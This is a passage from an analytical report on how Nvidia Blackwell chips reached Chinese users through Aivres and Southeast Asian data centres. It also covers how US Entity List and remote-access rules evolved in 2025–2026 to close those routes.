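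The restrictions were due to return on 10 November 2026. Days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), without giving a reason for the extension or its length. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the truce between the two countries. As of early December 2026, the restrictions will return in January unless BIS acts again.

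### Naming companies or setting a threshold

Listing companies by name lets exporters search for them. Under an ownership test, exporters must trace shareholders through several layers of companies, often with incomplete records. Egan and colleagues advised companies to use the suspension to fill gaps in what they knew about ownership. Naming also requires officials to have specific facts about each company, whereas an ownership threshold could restrict an Inspur-owned air transport business that had nothing to do with supercomputers. Officials can also name a company that its listed parent controls with a minority stake, as they did with Inspur Information.

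The main argument for an ownership threshold is speed. BIS took two years to add six Inspur companies, while Inspur Information added nine subsidiaries in 2025 alone. A threshold would cover new majority-owned companies from the day they were founded. It would also avoid relying on their names, which are unreliable even for companies BIS has already listed. The BIS entry for Inspur Information includes the aliases "Incumber", "Wave" and "Chao Chao", some of which look like poor translations of the Chinese name. However, a listed owner could avoid the threshold by reducing its stake to 49% while keeping control.

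The two methods would work best together in Inspur's case. BIS had to name Inspur Information because its parent owned too little of it for an ownership rule to apply, but such a rule could then have covered the companies that Inspur Information owned. While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, only the listing by name is in effect.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a different test. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters must check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from those countries. The test applies whether or not BIS has listed the customer, so it doesn't depend on finding every Inspur subsidiary.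 But it covers only advanced chips, not the ordinary parts that go into most servers.

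## Nvidia servers through Aivres and Southeast Asia

BIS has never listed Inspur's former US business, a California server maker now called Aivres. Aivres buys Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are two generations newer than the A100 and which US rules keep out of China. Since 2024, it has exported billions of dollars' worth of equipment to Southeast Asia, where some buyers rent computing power to Chinese companies.

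### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

Aivres operated as Inspur Systems until 2023. Inspur Information's half-year report that August used the name Aivres Systems for its wholly owned US distribution unit, which an earlier filing had called Inspur Systems, according to Asia Times. Its annual report in April 2024 did not mention Aivres or any US operations. Inspur Information had presumably sold or transferred the unit by then, but it is unclear to whom. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* notes that Aivres does not publicly disclose its ownership.

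The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held 33% of Aivres. PC Gamer's summary of the investigation, *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, places the one-third stake in Aivres's parent company. Inspur's holding is well below half in both versions. Some Chinese commentators say China Greatwall Technology, a state-owned company not on the Entity List, now fully controls Aivres, but Asia Times found that they cited no official announcement.

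Aivres kept the same offices and workforce after its name change, according to Eastern Mirror, an Indian newspaper that summarised a New York Times investigation. Press reports often call Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur for this reason, though a one-third stake does not prove control.

Nvidia still lists Aivres as an "elite" partner, the highest tier of its partnership programme, according to Faisal (2026) in *CBS Investigation*. In May 2026, Nvidia named Aivres among more than twenty companies starting full production of servers with its next generation of AI technology.

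### Why the controls missed it

Nvidia's sale to Aivres takes place inside the United States, so it is not an export and needs no licence.

The Entity List did not change this, because BIS named neither Inspur Systems nor Aivres. The suspended Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres either, because it is an American company and Inspur reportedly owns less than half of it.

Aivres does export when it ships a finished server to Malaysia or Indonesia, but until November 2026 the United States had no general licence requirement for sending advanced chips to those two countries. The Biden administration had issued such a requirement in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule.

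In the last step, a Chinese company uses the chips remotely. It logs in to a data centre in Jakarta or Malaysia, runs its software there and receives the results. Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican who supports a bill to control such access, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for it.

Eastern Mirror notes that American law bars any company in the world from buying restricted products on behalf of a blacklisted one. This rule still applied to Aivres throughout, so its American address would not have made it legal to buy chips for Inspur Group. Whether Aivres did so depends on who directed the purchases and who received the goods, which public information about its ownership doesn't show.

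### INF Tech and the Jakarta servers

The Wall Street Journal's November 2025 investigation traced one set of machines from California to a Chinese user. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, Aivres built 32 server racks with 72 Blackwell chips each, 2,304 in total. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the racks for about $100 million and had them in place at its Jakarta site by October 2025. The customer for their computing power was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care.

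Sources told the Journal that Aivres, which supplied the hardware, had also found INF Tech as a client for Indosat, and that Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after INF Tech had signed. If so, Aivres knew before it shipped the racks that a Chinese company would use them.

INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. University representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract.

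Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were not on the Entity List, and the chips stayed in Indonesia. Critics of such deals worry more about Beijing's power to compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state than about what these customers do now.

INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers face the same rules and that Indosat supports any customer that meets them. Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments. It also said the Biden administration's controls had crippled innovation and ceded ground to foreign rivals.

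In the more detailed account of this investigation from Tom's Hardware, the racks are in Jakarta and INF Tech has access to their computing power. Several summaries are misleading about the location. PC Gamer wrote that the chips "made their way to China", and Asia Times wrote that the Journal had reported the diversion of some Aivres servers into China. The location matters because sending the racks to Shanghai would have required a licence.

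### ByteDance's plan in Malaysia

In March 2026 the Journal reported a plan about sixteen times as large. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, according to *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Tanna and Christy, 2026). Aolani buys its servers from Aivres. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion.

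The Journal described a plan, citing people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A subheading on one republished copy of the Reuters article says ByteDance had already acquired 36,000 chips and names a different model, the B300, but the article supports neither statement. An Aolani spokesman told the Journal the company was operating with about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the projected cost.

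ByteDance intended to use the machines for AI research and development outside China and to meet global customer demand. Aolani said it strictly followed export rules, according to the news site Parameter. Nvidia, ByteDance and Aolani did not immediately respond to Reuters.

ByteDance was also considering buying Nvidia chips under a US license. Reuters had reported in February that the US government was willing to let ByteDance buy the H200, which is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but that Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed conditions on the chip's use.

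### The New York Times on $5.6 billion of exports

The New York Times reported on 6 September 2026 that Aivres had sent at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips and similar equipment made up more than $3 billion of that.

These totals come from trade records that the newspaper analysed with ImportGenius, a company that collects shipping data. Its reporters also examined corporate documents and supply contracts, visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California, and interviewed more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts. This evidence is stronger than the anonymous accounts of the ByteDance plan because it concerns goods that had already left the United States. But shipping records do not show who used a server after it reached its destination.

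The Times found that some of the recipients provided cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Liberty Times (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a Russian summary of later American reporting, names the recipients as Aolani and Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, both operating in Malaysia. If Aolani had only $100 million of hardware in use in March 2026, that hardware and the Jakarta racks, which cost about the same, make up only a small part of the total. In that case, most of the Blackwell machines must have gone to Megaspeed or to buyers that these summaries don't name, unless Aolani had a large stock that it had not yet switched on.

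Inspur, Aivres, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the Times, and Megaspeed offered no comment. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company does not support the diversion of its products, and that it sells to well-known partners and works with them to make sure sales comply with US export controls. Four officials told the newspaper that the federal government had begun looking into Aivres's business, though it was unclear how far the inquiry had progressed.

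Inspur Information's shares fell 3.8% the next day. A columnist on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney argued that sanctions on Aivres would not hurt the listed company, because Aivres was now a sister company rather than a subsidiary. He also thought the sanctions would reduce the supply of advanced chips to the wider Inspur group, but he offered no evidence that Aivres was supplying the group. Supplying it would be much more serious than renting out servers abroad.

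### Evidence of chips inside China

Liberty Times described deliveries to data centres and technology companies in Southeast Asia, and a separate supply line into China that ran through a Chinese company called Maginfra. This longer account does not support Eastern Mirror's statement that Aivres's exports were diverted from Southeast Asia to China.

Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. Over 1,500 of them were priced like advanced AI machines. The company has no obvious formal tie to Inspur, but it has a state-owned background and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur. The Times also found that Chinese universities, some involved in defence research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips. In November 2025 Maginfra signed a $165 million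 contract to sell high-performance computing technology to a unit of a Chinese state-owned bank. William George, research director of ImportGenius, said the signs made it hard not to think of a network backed by the Chinese state and used to evade export controls.

If those 1,500 servers contained Blackwell chips, someone probably broke US law by sending them to China without a licence, whether or not Maginfra was on any list. But their high price is only indirect evidence that they did. The published findings also do not show that Maginfra's imports came from Aivres, and Malaysia receives AI servers from other manufacturers.

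Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, who founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed also reportedly bought from Aivres, so Aivres might have built some of the machines in Shanghai.

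### The measures of May and November 2026

According to Asia Times, BIS guidance issued in May 2026 required chipmakers to get an export licence before selling advanced computing products to any company whose ultimate parent was based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. This covered a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance but did little to stop the rentals, because it did not cover Indosat, which had a Chinese customer but not a Chinese parent.

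The November rule, which took effect on 19 November, deals with the customer. BIS (2026) said it was designed to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule changes the route through Southeast Asia in two main ways, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

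Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS cited the risk of diversion. The requirement excludes recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction.

Second, an exporter needs a licence anywhere in the world if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Going by Nvidia's published speeds, a Blackwell chip of the kind in Jakarta scores roughly 40,000, so about 300 of them reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 chips would total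 more than seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 about 120 times.

BIS adds together the chips at all sites that an operator runs as a single network, so spreading them over several such sites doesn't avoid the threshold. The rule also applies when an operator changes the use of chips it already has, for example by moving them from a Malaysian customer to a Chinese one.

| Step | Before May 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
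|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres in California | No licence, since nothing leaves the country | No change |
| Aivres ships servers to a Malaysian cloud company | No general licence requirement | Licence required |
| The cloud company rents more than the threshold to ByteDance | Legal without a licence, in the view of the lawyers cited on the Jakarta deal | Supplying chips for this use requires a licence |
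| Someone sends the servers on to China | Licence required | Licence required |

The rule controls the chips rather than their rental, so BIS did not need the new legal power that McCormick wanted. He supports the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access directly. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not approved it as of September. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times objected that cloud computing exists to separate hardware from its users, and predicted that such laws would only lead to legal disputes.

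Data centres that were serving large Chinese customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The legal status of these earlier arrangements is likely to be disputed. BIS made statements about it in the rule that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", so the government may not share the lawyers' view that the Jakarta rental was legal.

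Nvidia reacted quickly by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia* (Liew, 2026). Faisal names Dell and Supermicro among the companies told to stop. If Nvidia gave Aivres the same instruction, the largest known part of Aivres's export business has stopped for now.

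### Megaspeed's listing and the CBS investigation

On 23 November BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed. The Justice Department is investigating allegations that Megaspeed got around export restrictions to obtain chips for use by China. Aivres now needs a licence to ship even ordinary parts to Megaspeed. Three days after the listing, Faisal reported that Aivres itself was still not on the list.

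That week, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) described two of Nvidia's customers as Chinese-owned. Faisal and Kommersant both identify them as Aivres and RiCloud AI. The description fits RiCloud better, because its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen, whereas the only reported figure for Inspur's stake in Aivres is about a third. The US government has accused neither company of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

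RiCloud's case also shows that the May guidance changed little inside the United States. Nvidia records its sales to RiCloud as domestic, and was still selling to it six months after BIS told chipmakers to get export licences for buyers with Chinese parent companies. Aivres could keep buying in California in the same way, even if its ultimate parent turned out to be Chinese.
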